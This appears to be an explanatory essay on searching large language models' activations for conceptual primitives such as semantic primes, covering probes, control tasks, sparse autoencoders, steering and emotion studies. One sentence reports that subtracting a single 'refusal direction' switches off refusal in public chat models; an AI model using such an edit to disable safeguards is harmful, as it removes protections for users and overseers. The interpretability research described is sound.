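# Recovering Conceptual Primitives from the Internal Representations of Large Language Models

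## What is a conceptual primitive, and what would count as finding one in a language model?

A conceptual primitive is a concept that contains no simpler concepts and that people use to build others. Leibniz imagined an "alphabet of human thoughts", a catalogue of concepts so simple that no definition could make them clearer. Combining them would produce all other concepts. Linguists, computer scientists and psychologists returned to the idea in the second half of the twentieth century. They still disagree about which concepts are primitive, how many there are and whether everyone shares them.

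Large language models offer a new kind of evidence. A model learns to use words largely from text, without anyone giving it a list of basic concepts, and researchers with access to it can inspect every number it computes. If word meanings are built from a small stock of parts, those numbers may contain traces of them.

### One meaning taken apart

The verb *lie*, as in "Tom lied to Ann", looks like a single idea. Anna Wierzbicka, the Polish-Australian linguist behind the theory called the Natural Semantic Metalanguage (NSM), paraphrased it in four short lines. Her long-time collaborator Cliff Goddard reprints them in *Bad Arguments Against Semantic Primitives* (1998). Each line excludes something that is not a lie, or adds something that speakers hear in the word:

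| Line of the paraphrase | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| X said something to person Y | Silently misleading Y would count as a lie |
| X knew it was not true | An honest mistake would count |
| X said it because X wanted Y to think it was true | Sarcasm would count |
| people think it is bad if someone does this | The word would lose its note of blame |

NSM researchers call such a paraphrase an explication. It is written in semantic primes, the word meanings they treat as basic. This one uses SAY, KNOW, NOT, TRUE, BECAUSE, WANT, THINK, BAD and a few more. The status of TRUE was uncertain at the time. Goddard's 1998 list includes it only as a candidate, but by 2002 it was a full member. Analysts tend to add a prime after repeatedly needing a word that they cannot paraphrase.

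Meaning depends on how the primes are arranged as well as on which ones are used. "X wanted Y to think it" and "Y wanted X to think it" use the same primes but describe different events. NSM therefore also has a grammar. Griffith University's *Chart of NSM Semantic Primes* (2017) lists the sentence frames that each prime allows. For instance, someone can do something *to* or *with* someone else, but DO cannot take "about". The chart also excludes relative clauses, comparatives, and common English words such as *and* and *make*, because some languages have no equivalent.

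### Five proposals about what the parts are

*The Structure of a Semantic Theory* (Katz and Fodor, 1963) began the modern debate. It splits each sense of a word into semantic markers, which recur across the vocabulary, and a distinguisher, which holds whatever is peculiar to that sense. The everyday sense of *bachelor* has markers for human and male, and a distinguisher for never having married. The philosopher Keith Begley traces Jerrold Katz's comparison of meanings with atoms back to this paper, where the markers stand for "atomic concepts". The evidence for markers comes from what speakers notice about sentences. For example, "female uncle" is grammatical but odd, because the markers for female and male clash. Katz later held that a theory of meaning should predict all the semantic properties and relations of a language's sentences, and no false ones. He also came to regard the concepts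 behind the markers as common to all languages, but the 1963 paper drew its evidence from English and gave no full inventory. Jerry Fodor later rejected decomposition altogether.

Roger Schank, who built computer programs, developed a theory called conceptual dependency in the early 1970s. In it, a program translates each sentence into a diagram of primitive acts, with slots for the actor and the object. In the standard examples, given in course notes from Cardiff University, ATRANS, the transfer of an abstract relation such as ownership, covers *give*; PTRANS, a change of physical location, covers *go*; and MTRANS, a transfer of information, covers *tell*. *Buy* needs no act of its own because the theory represents it as two ATRANS acts, one transferring money to the seller and the other transferring goods to the buyer. According to Furcy's (1999) summary, Schank held that this conceptual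 base is "interlingual".

Schank argued for a short list of primitives on grounds of economy. The same few structures recurred when sentences were laid out as actor, action and object, and working programs used them. That is decent evidence that a short list is enough for a program's task, but weak evidence that all humans share it. The number of acts on the list also varied. Schank at one point counted twelve, while the University of Texas at Austin's *Conceptual Dependency* puts the number at "14 or so". *Primitive Concepts Underlying Verbs of Thought* (Schank, Goldman and colleagues, 1972) argued that three mental acts are enough for verbs of thought, though its analysis also needed a notion of immediate memory.

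Ray Jackendoff's conceptual semantics, set out in books from 1983 and 1990, also has a single universal set of primitives, but they are abstract and need not match any ordinary word exactly. Much of his evidence comes from grammar. English uses the same pattern in *the train went to Leeds*, *the house went to her niece* and *the light went from green to red*, and Jackendoff takes movement in space, change of ownership and change of state to share one element, GO. Goddard notes that Jackendoff also differs from NSM in expecting that some meaning cannot be analysed into primitives, whereas Wierzbicka thinks analysis can and should be exhaustive.

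Developmental psychologists look for the starting point in infants. In *Core Knowledge*, Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler (2007) proposed four inborn systems, for objects, agents, number and space, and possibly a fifth for social partners. The main evidence is how long babies look at events. They look longer when an object seems to pass through a solid barrier than when it stops, which suggests that the first event surprised them. Experiments with other animals and with adults from different cultures support the claim that the systems are universal. But core knowledge differs from semantic primes. Each system is a small set of expectations about the world, and nobody claims that the meaning of *lie* can be broken down into those expectations. A language model could have either core knowledge or semantic primes without the other.

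### The semantic primes and the case for them

Of these proposals NSM is the easiest to test on a model, because it comes with a complete published inventory. The Griffith chart has 65 primes, grouped here roughly as NSM researchers group them:

| Category | Primes |
|---|---|
| Persons and things | I, YOU, SOMEONE, PEOPLE, SOMETHING, BODY |
| Kinds and parts | KIND, PART |
| Determiners | THIS, THE SAME, OTHER |
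| Quantifiers | ONE, TWO, SOME, MANY, FEW, ALL |
| Evaluation and size | GOOD, BAD, BIG, SMALL |
| Mind | KNOW, THINK, WANT, DON'T WANT, FEEL, SEE, HEAR |
| Speech | SAY, WORDS, TRUE |
| Actions and events | DO, HAPPEN, MOVE |
| Being and possession | THERE IS, BE (SOMEWHERE), BE (SOMEONE/SOMETHING), MINE |
| Life and death | LIVE, DIE |
| Time | TIME, MOMENT, NOW, BEFORE, AFTER, A SHORT TIME, A LONG TIME, FOR SOME TIME |
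| Space | PLACE, HERE, NEAR, FAR, ABOVE, BELOW, INSIDE, SIDE, TOUCH |
| Logic | NOT, IF, BECAUSE, CAN, MAYBE |
| Degree and likeness | VERY, MORE, LIKE |

The number of primes took four decades to settle. In *"Semantic Primitives", fifty years later*, Wierzbicka (2021) counts 14 in her first list, from 1972, and still defends 11 of them. Goddard counts 13 in the same list. The online database Concepticon records later lists of 59 primes in 2002 (*Concept list Goddard 2002 59*) and 63 in 2011 (*Concept list Goddard 2011 63*). The count reached 65 in 2014 and has stayed there, although Wierzbicka and Goddard have since replaced HAVE with MINE. They regard the inventory as complete.

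They claim that every language has a word, part of a word or fixed phrase for each prime, though it may have other meanings too, and that the primes combine in the same ways in every language. Goddard and Wierzbicka published the first large test in 1994. It looked for 39 of the current primes in a varied sample of languages, of which only French was European. Specialists found almost all the primes in almost all the languages. Goddard (2002), in *The Search for the Shared Semantic Core of All Languages*, acknowledges that the candidates came from close analysis of English and other European languages, and that fieldworkers then looked for equivalents elsewhere. Nobody had started with a non-European language and worked out its primes independently. A linguist looking for a counterpart of BECAUSE is more likely to find one than a linguist who starts without a list, so the agreement is weaker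 evidence than it would be if the analyses had been independent.

Reports vary widely on how many languages researchers have covered. *Towards Universal Semantics with Large Language Models* (Baartmans, Raffel and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 90, the Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Universal communication* gives more than thirty, and the NSM researchers' own site, NSM Approach, has tables of primes for 27. The larger figures presumably include partial studies. Still, the primes translate across languages better than most familiar words would. Even *go*, *water* and *eat* lack exact equivalents in some languages, according to an abstract in the NSM Approach bibliography of Goddard's work.

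PART is the most contested of the proposed primes. Nash and Wilkins deny that Warlpiri, an Australian language, has a word for it. Wierzbicka replies that Warlpiri speakers can say that a body *has* many *things*, and that "thing" in this frame means "part". Two other linguists take intermediate positions. Nicholas Evans expects a solid core of shared primes and an outer set that differs from language to language. Kenneth Hale accepted universal concepts "virtually without reservation" but doubted that every language has words for all of them. On Hale's view, a primitive can lack a word of its own, so a researcher who examined only what a model computes at the word *part* could miss such a primitive.

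### How few words can define the rest?

Dictionaries provide a rough check on the size of any inventory of primitives. The Longman and Cambridge learners' dictionaries are supposed to define everything with about 2,000 familiar words. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014) found that neither does, and calculated how small a defining vocabulary could be.

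They treated each dictionary as a network with an arrow from every defining word to the word it defines. Suppose a dictionary defines *big* as "large" and *large* as "big". A reader who knows neither word can't learn them from these definitions, but a reader who knows one can learn the other. A set of known words is therefore enough to learn the rest of the dictionary exactly when it includes at least one word from every such loop of definitions. Graph theorists call such a set a feedback vertex set.

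Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues first discarded the words not used in any definition, then the words used only to define those already discarded, and so on. About a tenth of each dictionary remained, which they named the Kernel. Within it they searched for the MinSet, the smallest set of words whose removal breaks every loop of definitions. No known algorithm solves this problem quickly in general, and the sets they found for the two bigger dictionaries are close to the minimum size but may not be the smallest possible.

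| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | MinSet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

The smallest of these sets is nearly six times as large as the list of primes, and the largest is more than twenty times as large. This gap does not refute the figure of 65, because the two counts cover different things. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues left out function words such as *if*, but many primes (IF, NOT, BECAUSE, THIS) are function words. They also kept only the first meaning of each word and ignored word order inside definitions, whereas an explication depends on its syntax. Lexicographers also do not try to minimise their vocabulary, so rewriting the definitions with that aim could presumably reduce the number.

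A bigger problem for the idea of primitives is that every dictionary has a vast number of MinSets, all the same size. As with *big* and *large*, knowing either word is enough to break the loop. The definitions therefore determine how many words a reader must already know, but not which ones. The words in a MinSet also aren't basic in any deeper sense, since the dictionary defines every one of them.

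*Self reference in word definitions* (2011) traced what happens in WordNet when a reader keeps looking up the words in each definition. Within thirty steps, nearly every path led into the same core of 6,310 words, out of 79,689 entries. This core is much larger than a MinSet because it contains whole loops of definitions rather than one word from each. Its size is very close to that of the largest group of mutually defining words that Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues found in WordNet, which has 6,392 words, even though the two analyses prepared the data differently. These results suggest that dictionaries have a compact core, but its words define one another and there is no more basic layer beneath them.

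### What there is to look at inside a model

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The model then updates each token's vector through a stack of layers, using the tokens before it, so *bank* gets a different vector after *river* than after *savings*. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each activation. The model uses the activation at the last layer to predict the next token. These numbers are unlabeled, and a concept may correspond to a pattern across many of them, so researchers need tools such as probes and sparse autoencoders to look for concepts.

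Baartmans and colleagues gave several models three expert examples and asked them to write an explication of *rough*. GPT-4o's explication used "contact" and "points", which are not primes, and fit *pointy* better than *rough*. Two small models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, did better than GPT-4o overall after being trained for the task. All of this evidence concerns the text that models produce. A model could learn to write flawless explications while its activations followed a quite different scheme.

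### Five requirements

We can separate the claim that a model has conceptual primitives into five requirements. An experiment usually tests only one or two of them.

The inventory must be much smaller than the set of concepts built from it, and it should stop growing as researchers examine more words, as the list of primes did in 2014. The data must also determine its size. If a researcher sets a method to return 65 units, the result gives no information about how many primitives there are.

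It must be complete, which means that every other concept in the chosen range can come from its members by combination, with nothing left over. NSM allows intermediate steps here. An explication may contain "semantic molecules", non-basic words such as *hands* or *sharp*, provided that they reduce to primes in their turn. The usual test is substitution: the analyst puts the explication in place of the word in real sentences and checks that the meaning survives. Baartmans and colleagues turned this into a number. They hide a word *w* in a passage *x*, ask a model to guess it with and without the explication *e*, and compute

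log p(*w* | *x*, *e*) − log p(*w* | *x*).

A positive value means that the explication helped, but not that it is complete. For example, "it barks" would help greatly with *dog* but leaves out most of what a dog is. The matching test for activations measures how much of a complex concept's activation can be reconstructed from the activations of its supposed parts, and what is left over.

The members must be irreducible, meaning that none can be built from the others. Goddard concedes that nobody can prove this absolutely, and that an analyst can only report that every attempt at reduction has failed so far. Some items on the list still look reducible. DON'T WANT, for example, looks like a combination of NOT and WANT, which are both on the list too. The likely defence is that "I don't want to go" expresses resistance, whereas NOT plus WANT would express only the absence of a wish. In a model,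 a unit fails this requirement if closer inspection splits it into more basic units that the model also uses elsewhere.

A primitive must be reused across many concepts. Goddard's explications of *lie*, *happy*, *envious*, *watch* and *break* all use BECAUSE, and all except *break* use WANT. A unit in a language model that responds to only one complex concept, however reliably, does not meet this requirement.

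Finally, the model's computation must depend on the proposed primitives. If a model uses WANT to process *lie* and *envious*, then removing WANT should impair its handling of both words but not of *break*. This requirement does not come from NSM. Goddard expressly disclaims the idea that people compose their thoughts in primes or break sentences down into primes as they listen. Schank, however, designed his programs to compute with their primitive acts.

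Suppose a researcher finds a unit in a model that is active at *lied*, *envious*, *happy* and *watched* but not at *broke*. This candidate for WANT passes the test of reuse. But when she removes it, the model explains why Tom lied to Ann just as well as before. The unit tracks wanting, but on this evidence the model does not need it. Its activity may be a by-product that plays no part in the answer, or the model may hold the same information in a second place. She would need another experiment to find out which.

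## How do probes and sparse autoencoders look for a concept?

Before researchers can remove a candidate for WANT, they have to find one among the unlabelled numbers in a model's activations. They mostly use two tools. A probe checks for a concept the researcher has already chosen, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks activations into parts without being given a list of concepts. Both tools normally assume that a concept corresponds to a direction.

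### Concepts as directions

An activation is a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one axis for each number. A direction in that space is also a list of numbers. To measure how far the arrow extends along a direction, we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results. This sum, the dot product, is large when the arrow points along the direction, zero when the two are at right angles, and negative when they point opposite ways.

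Older networks that gave each word one fixed vector provided an early hint that directions carry meaning. Taking the vector for *king*, subtracting *man* and adding *woman* gives a vector close to *queen*, as if one direction encoded gender and another royalty. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, popularised a general version of this idea, the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that an activation *h* is a sum of features, each with its own direction *W* and a strength *x*:

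*h* = *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + *x*₃*W*₃ + …

If the semantic primes were features of this kind, the activation at *lied* might contain a lot of the SAY direction, some of WANT and BAD, and none of BIG. Elhage and colleagues also give a reason to expect networks to store features as directions. A network's arithmetic is mostly multiplying and adding, so the next layer can pick out a feature stored along a direction in one step. A feature stored in a more complicated way would take several layers to decode.

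*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak version, in which some features are. The strong version looks false. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, represent the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can treat any counterexample as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to state the claim for a specific model, layer, feature and set of texts.

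Finding a direction for one concept does not show that a model has one for another. In Llama 2 7B, Park and colleagues found directions for gender, plurality and the relation between a country and its capital, but none for the relation between a whole and its parts. That missing direction matters in a search for primitives because PART is on the NSM list. The well-known arithmetic with *king* and *queen* is also less dependable than its fame suggests. With GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, it solved 75% of such analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger one.

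### More concepts than dimensions

A space with 768 dimensions, like that of the smallest GPT-2, has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another. The 65 semantic primes would fit easily, but a language model also has to represent names, topics, grammar and much else. Elhage and colleagues propose that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly, which they call superposition.

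Two dimensions are enough to show how it works. Suppose that each activation has just two numbers and must store five concepts. The best arrangement spreads the directions evenly, like the corners of a pentagon, with WANT at 0°, KNOW at 72°, SAY at 144°, BAD at 216° and BIG at 288°. The table gives the dot product of each direction with three activations, where every concept present has a strength of 1:

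| Concepts present | WANT | KNOW | SAY | BAD | BIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WANT | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| WANT and KNOW | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| WANT and SAY | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only WANT is present, KNOW and BIG still read 0.31. This is interference, and a network can remove it by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and replacing negative results with zero. When WANT and KNOW are both present, each reads 1.31 instead of 1 (Levine, 2026, uses the same example in *Math for AI safety*). That error is tolerable, but the last row shows a real failure. The directions for WANT and SAY add up to 0.62 times the direction for KNOW, so nobody could tell from this activation alone whether it contains WANT and SAY at full strength or a weaker KNOW.

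Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once, a condition known as sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, in a pentagon. The data were artificial, and Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

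Overlapping directions interfere less in larger spaces. Two directions picked at random in 768 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.04 in size, compared with 0.31 for neighbours in the pentagon, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But primitives are an awkward case for the theory. If WANT and BECAUSE contribute to a large share of the vocabulary, as NSM claims, they are not rare and will often occur together. A model that did use primitives might therefore work better if it kept them out of superposition altogether.

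### Training a probe

To test for WANT with a probe, a researcher first collects sentences and labels one word in each. *Lied* and *watched* get a 1, because their explications contain WANT, and *broke* gets a 0. She then runs the sentences through the model and saves the activation *h* at each labelled word, always from the same layer. The probe consists of a weight vector *w*, with one weight for each number in the activation, and an offset *b*. It estimates the probability that the label is 1 as

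*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)).

If *w* = (2, −1), *b* = −1 and the activation *h* is (1.5, 0.4), the score *w*·*h* + *b* is 3 − 0.4 − 1 = 1.6, and the estimate *p* is 0.83. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to match the estimates to the labels as closely as possible, and leaves the language model unchanged. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on examples kept out of training. If the probe is accurate on those examples, *w* is a candidate for the WANT direction.

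A probe's result depends heavily on the choice of labels. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Nanda and colleagues of OthelloGPT, a small network trained on move lists from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, but probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The network represented the board along directions, but not in the terms the researchers first guessed. A failed probe for WANT could likewise mean that the model represents a concept slightly different from NSM's WANT.

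### Did the model know it, or did the probe learn it?

A high score is also ambiguous, because a probe is itself trained and, with enough examples, can learn a task that the model never solved. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe, which can learn to match the vector for *walk* with the label "verb" without using any information about the word's role in the sentence.

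Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. They worked with ELMo, a language model from 2018, and a set of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared, so *walk* might become a preposition throughout. No grammatical knowledge helps with these tags, and a probe can get them right only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Their results for ELMo's first layer, in percent, include:

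| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate. But the large probe learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate (96.6%) than one on the first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise.

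However, random labels are an imperfect test of how much a probe learns for itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that uses prompts instead of training a separate classifier, and found that it reached 74% accuracy on random part-of-speech tags. That score suggests the method learns much of the task itself, but the paper's other tests suggested that it learns little. The control assumes that activations contain no information about the random tags, yet an activation usually reveals which word it belongs to, and the word determines the tag.

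Probes for semantic primes are especially open to memorisation because every occurrence of a word has the same label. Each *lied* in the data is labelled 1, for example. Holding out whole words, such as by training on *lied* and *watched* and testing on *envied*, addresses this because memorised pairs don't help with a new word. But many words with WANT in their explications describe what goes on in people's minds, so a probe that detects mental vocabulary in general would do well on new words without finding WANT. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property. That goes too far, because Hewitt and Liang's control rules out memorisation but not the possibility that the probe is detecting a related property.

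Researchers can also control for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a chain of reasoning steps would work when transplanted. Early activations worked more often than late ones, so a probe could have scored well from position alone. The control shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers still beat it, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A similar control for WANT would shuffle the labels among mental verbs only, to see whether the probe separates those that contain WANT from those that don't.

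### Inside a sparse autoencoder

An SAE dispenses with labels. Researchers train it on activations from a large body of text, and its task is to rebuild each activation from a few directions. It has to learn the directions themselves as well as how much of each one an activation contains. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the basic design, which comes down to three equations:

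- Encoder: *z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ)
- Decoder: *ĥ* = *W*d*z* + *b*d
- Loss: *L* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

The encoder turns an activation *h* into *m* numbers, one for each latent. The activation function, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero, and a latent is active if its number is above zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction and adds the results to get the reconstruction *ĥ*. The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the latents' values, weighted by λ, which the researcher sets. A higher λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the values smaller.

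Take an SAE with three latents for activations with two numbers. Imagine that latent 1 stands for WANT, latent 2 for BAD, and latent 3 for a combination of the two, perhaps malice. The decoder's offset is zero, and λ is 0.1. For the activation *h* = (3, 4), the calculation is:

| Latent | Encoder weights | Offset | Before ReLU | After ReLU | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −2) | 0 | 3 − 8 = −5 | 0 | (1, 0) |
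| 2 | (−2, 1) | 0 | −6 + 4 = −2 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | −2 | 3 + 4 − 2 = 5 | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |

Only latent 3 is active. The reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which matches the activation exactly, so the loss is just the penalty, 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. A slightly different activation, (3, 5), gives latent 3 a value of 6 and a reconstruction of (3.6, 4.8). The squared error is then 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.4, the penalty is 0.6, and the loss is 1.0. Training starts from rough weights and repeatedly changes them to lower the average loss over all the activations.

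The SAE could also have rebuilt (3, 4) exactly from WANT and BAD, with values of 3 and 4, but the penalty would have been 0.7 instead of 0.5. If the dictionary has room for it, a single latent for the combination therefore gives a lower loss than two latents for its parts, which works against finding primitives.

The penalty also has the side effect of pulling values down. In the example, lowering latent 3 from 5 to 4.95 adds an error of 0.0025 but reduces the penalty by 0.005. Newer designs try to avoid this. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest values for each activation, so the researcher chooses *k* instead of λ. A gated SAE calculates separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, and applies the penalty only to the first calculation.

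### Giving a latent a name

After training, a latent has a direction and a list of texts on which it is active, but no label. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) describes the usual automatic procedure for adding one. A program collects the passages on which the latent is most active, and a second language model reads them and writes a short description, such as "legal clauses". To score the description, another model uses only that description and some new text to predict how active the latent will be at each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real values.

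Bills and colleagues introduced this procedure in 2023 for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, and researchers later extended it to latents. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or higher. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a single description fits them poorly. Latents are supposed to be easier to describe. Feldhus and Kopf add that even a high score is hard to interpret, since it may partly reflect the predicting model's skill at spotting patterns.

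Suppose a latent is most active on "wanted to leave", "hoped to win" and "wished to stay". The labels "wanting" and "a verb followed by *to*" fit these passages equally well. They can be told apart by testing the latent on "began to rain", which has a verb followed by *to* but no wanting, and on "envious", which should contain WANT but has no *to* after it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) treats every description as a hypothesis. It rates the evidence for a label as weak if it rests only on selected examples, moderate if the label predicts activity on unseen texts, and stronger if the label also holds up against near misses like "began to rain". A latent that is active whenever a text is *about* desire could also be labelled "wanting", but it would be detecting a topic rather than a primitive that forms part of the meaning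 of *lie*.

### Changing the activation

Good labels and accurate probes show what a model's activations contain. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers change an activation *h* and see how the output changes. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction *v*, so *h* becomes *h* + α*v*. In ablation, they remove the component of *h* along *v*. If *v* has length one, *h* becomes *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*. For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4).

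Levine compares steering with probing using the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table ...". A probe uses the activation at the last word to predict whether the subject is plural. A steering vector for the plural raises the probability of "are" as the next word relative to "is". The probe's vector and the steering vector can be the same. In several public chat models, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that predicts whether the model will refuse a request. Adding or subtracting that direction turns refusal on or off.

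A probe can find a direction that the model doesn't use. Suppose the first number in an activation records that the subject is plural, and the second usually rises with it but has no effect on later layers. A probe could read the plural from either number, but steering would work only by changing the first. Lee and colleagues therefore separate the claim that a feature is readable from the claim that the model uses it.

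Edits with an SAE need extra care because its reconstruction is never exact. In the earlier example, it turned (3, 5) into (3.6, 4.8). If a researcher sets latent 3 to zero and feeds the new reconstruction back into the model, she also discards the part of the activation that the SAE failed to capture. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend subtracting only the latent's contribution, 6 × (0.6, 0.8), from the original (3, 5), which leaves (−0.6, 0.2). She should also try a random change of the same size, since almost any large enough change will disturb a model, and check the output on words like *break* that shouldn't depend on WANT.

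Neither a positive nor a negative result is conclusive. Ablation can fail to change anything because the model has the same information elsewhere, as may have happened with the candidate for WANT and Tom's lie. Makelov and colleagues showed that a successful edit can also mislead. Suppose the imaginary activation has a third number, which is normally idle but would affect the choice between "is" and "are" if it changed. An edit takes the value along a direction that mixes the second and third numbers in a plural sentence, and copies it into a singular one. The difference in the second number then changes the third, which changes the answer through a route the model doesn't ordinarily use.

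Steering also cannot show that a concept is basic. In Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, Templeton and colleagues found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing its value made the model write about the bridge. But the Golden Gate Bridge is not a plausible conceptual primitive. Steering can give evidence that the model's computation depends on a unit, but not that the unit is irreducible or helps to build other concepts.

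### Who writes the list?

Probes and SAEs also differ in where their list of concepts comes from. For a probe, someone has to propose the concept first. If a researcher trained probes for the 65 semantic primes and all of them succeeded, she would know that the activations contain information about all 65. But probes for 65 arbitrary topics, such as cookery and tennis, might succeed just as well. Her result also would not reveal a missing 66th prime or show that DON'T WANT can be reduced to NOT and WANT.

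An SAE produces its own list of units, which may include some that no linguist has thought of, but the researcher sets the length of that list by choosing the number of latents before training. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionary sizes from 768 to 98,304. Because the researchers chose these sizes, the sizes are not evidence of how many basic concepts GPT-2 has.

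## Can proposed primitives be read from a model's activations, and does the model use them?

Researchers must choose a concept before they can probe for it, and NSM offers 65. The most direct test of these primes on activations is *Semantic Primes as Explanans for Emotion in Large Language Models* (2026), which looked for them in four instruction-tuned models: Llama-1B, Gemma-2B, Gemma-9B and OLMo-7B. An explanans is the part of an explanation that does the explaining. Researchers had already found directions for anger, joy and other emotions in many models, but the paper argues that these explain little, since it is circular to say that a model wrote an angry sentence because its anger direction was active. It also argues that dimensions such as pleasantness tend to be arbitrary, and that researchers have no rule for when to stop adding more. Primes would avoid both problems if NSM is right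 that they can't be broken down into anything simpler.

According to the abstract, the primes can be recovered from the models' activations. On one unnamed "reference model", the paper compares steering with primes to steering with appraisals, a rival set of building blocks from psychology. The abstract reports that even the best appraisal direction had only about a third of the effect on emotion of a prime-based direction, and was half as selective. It also claims that the model treats an explication as interchangeable with the emotion it describes. The paper concludes that primes "seem to be better explanans" than many alternatives. The abstract gives only ratios, so a threefold gain could mean 6 percentage points instead of 2, or 60 instead of 20.

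### The rival: appraisals

Appraisal theory holds that emotions come from how people evaluate their situation. For example, someone who blames themselves for a bad event feels guilty, while someone who blames another person feels angry. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) looked for such evaluations in ten instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Phi and Mistral families. They used 6,800 short descriptions of events. The writers of these descriptions had also chosen their emotion from a list of 13 and rated the event on 23 appraisals, such as how pleasant it was and who caused it.

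The performance of emotion probes levelled off around the middle layers of every model, at about layer 10 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B. Tak and colleagues also copied activations from one description into another. This had no effect in the early layers, but from about layer 10 onwards it usually transferred the emotion. That is good evidence that the model computes the emotion near this depth and uses the result.

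The evidence for appraisals is thinner. For each appraisal, Tak and colleagues trained a probe to predict the writers' ratings and took its weights as a direction. Ratings overlap (unpleasant events are often sudden, for example), so the researchers removed from each direction the part that the other 22 directions could reproduce. They added the remainder to the activations at layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B. Raising "other-agency", the sense that someone else was responsible, produced more anger, and lowering it produced more guilt. Raising pleasantness produced more joy and pride.

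These results fit the theory, but they would also fit a model that never uses appraisals. Descriptions labelled "guilt" tend to have high ratings for the writer's own responsibility, so probes for guilt and responsibility will have similar weights because their labels are correlated. The results by layer make this explanation more likely. In Llama 3.2 1B, the emotion and appraisal directions were most alike in the early layers, yet Tak and colleagues found that the appraisals were not linearly detectable there. They acknowledge that appraisals may be merely correlated with emotions, or that emotions may influence appraisals. The paper also gives conflicting results for its most interesting test, which raised pleasantness and other-agency together. The main text reports an increase in pride but not in joy, while the figure's caption reports an increase in joy.

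The best appraisal direction is therefore fairly easy to beat. If the primes study compared the best direction from each list, the primes also had an advantage simply because there are more of them. NSM has 65 primes and this dataset has 23 appraisals, and the best of 65 arbitrary directions will usually outperform the best of 23.

A stronger baseline would be a direction computed from examples of the emotion itself. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average over all emotions, and steered the model with the difference. This produced the intended emotion in 91.22% of held-out tests. A prime-based direction that came close to that figure would be impressive, because it would have been built without examples of the emotion.

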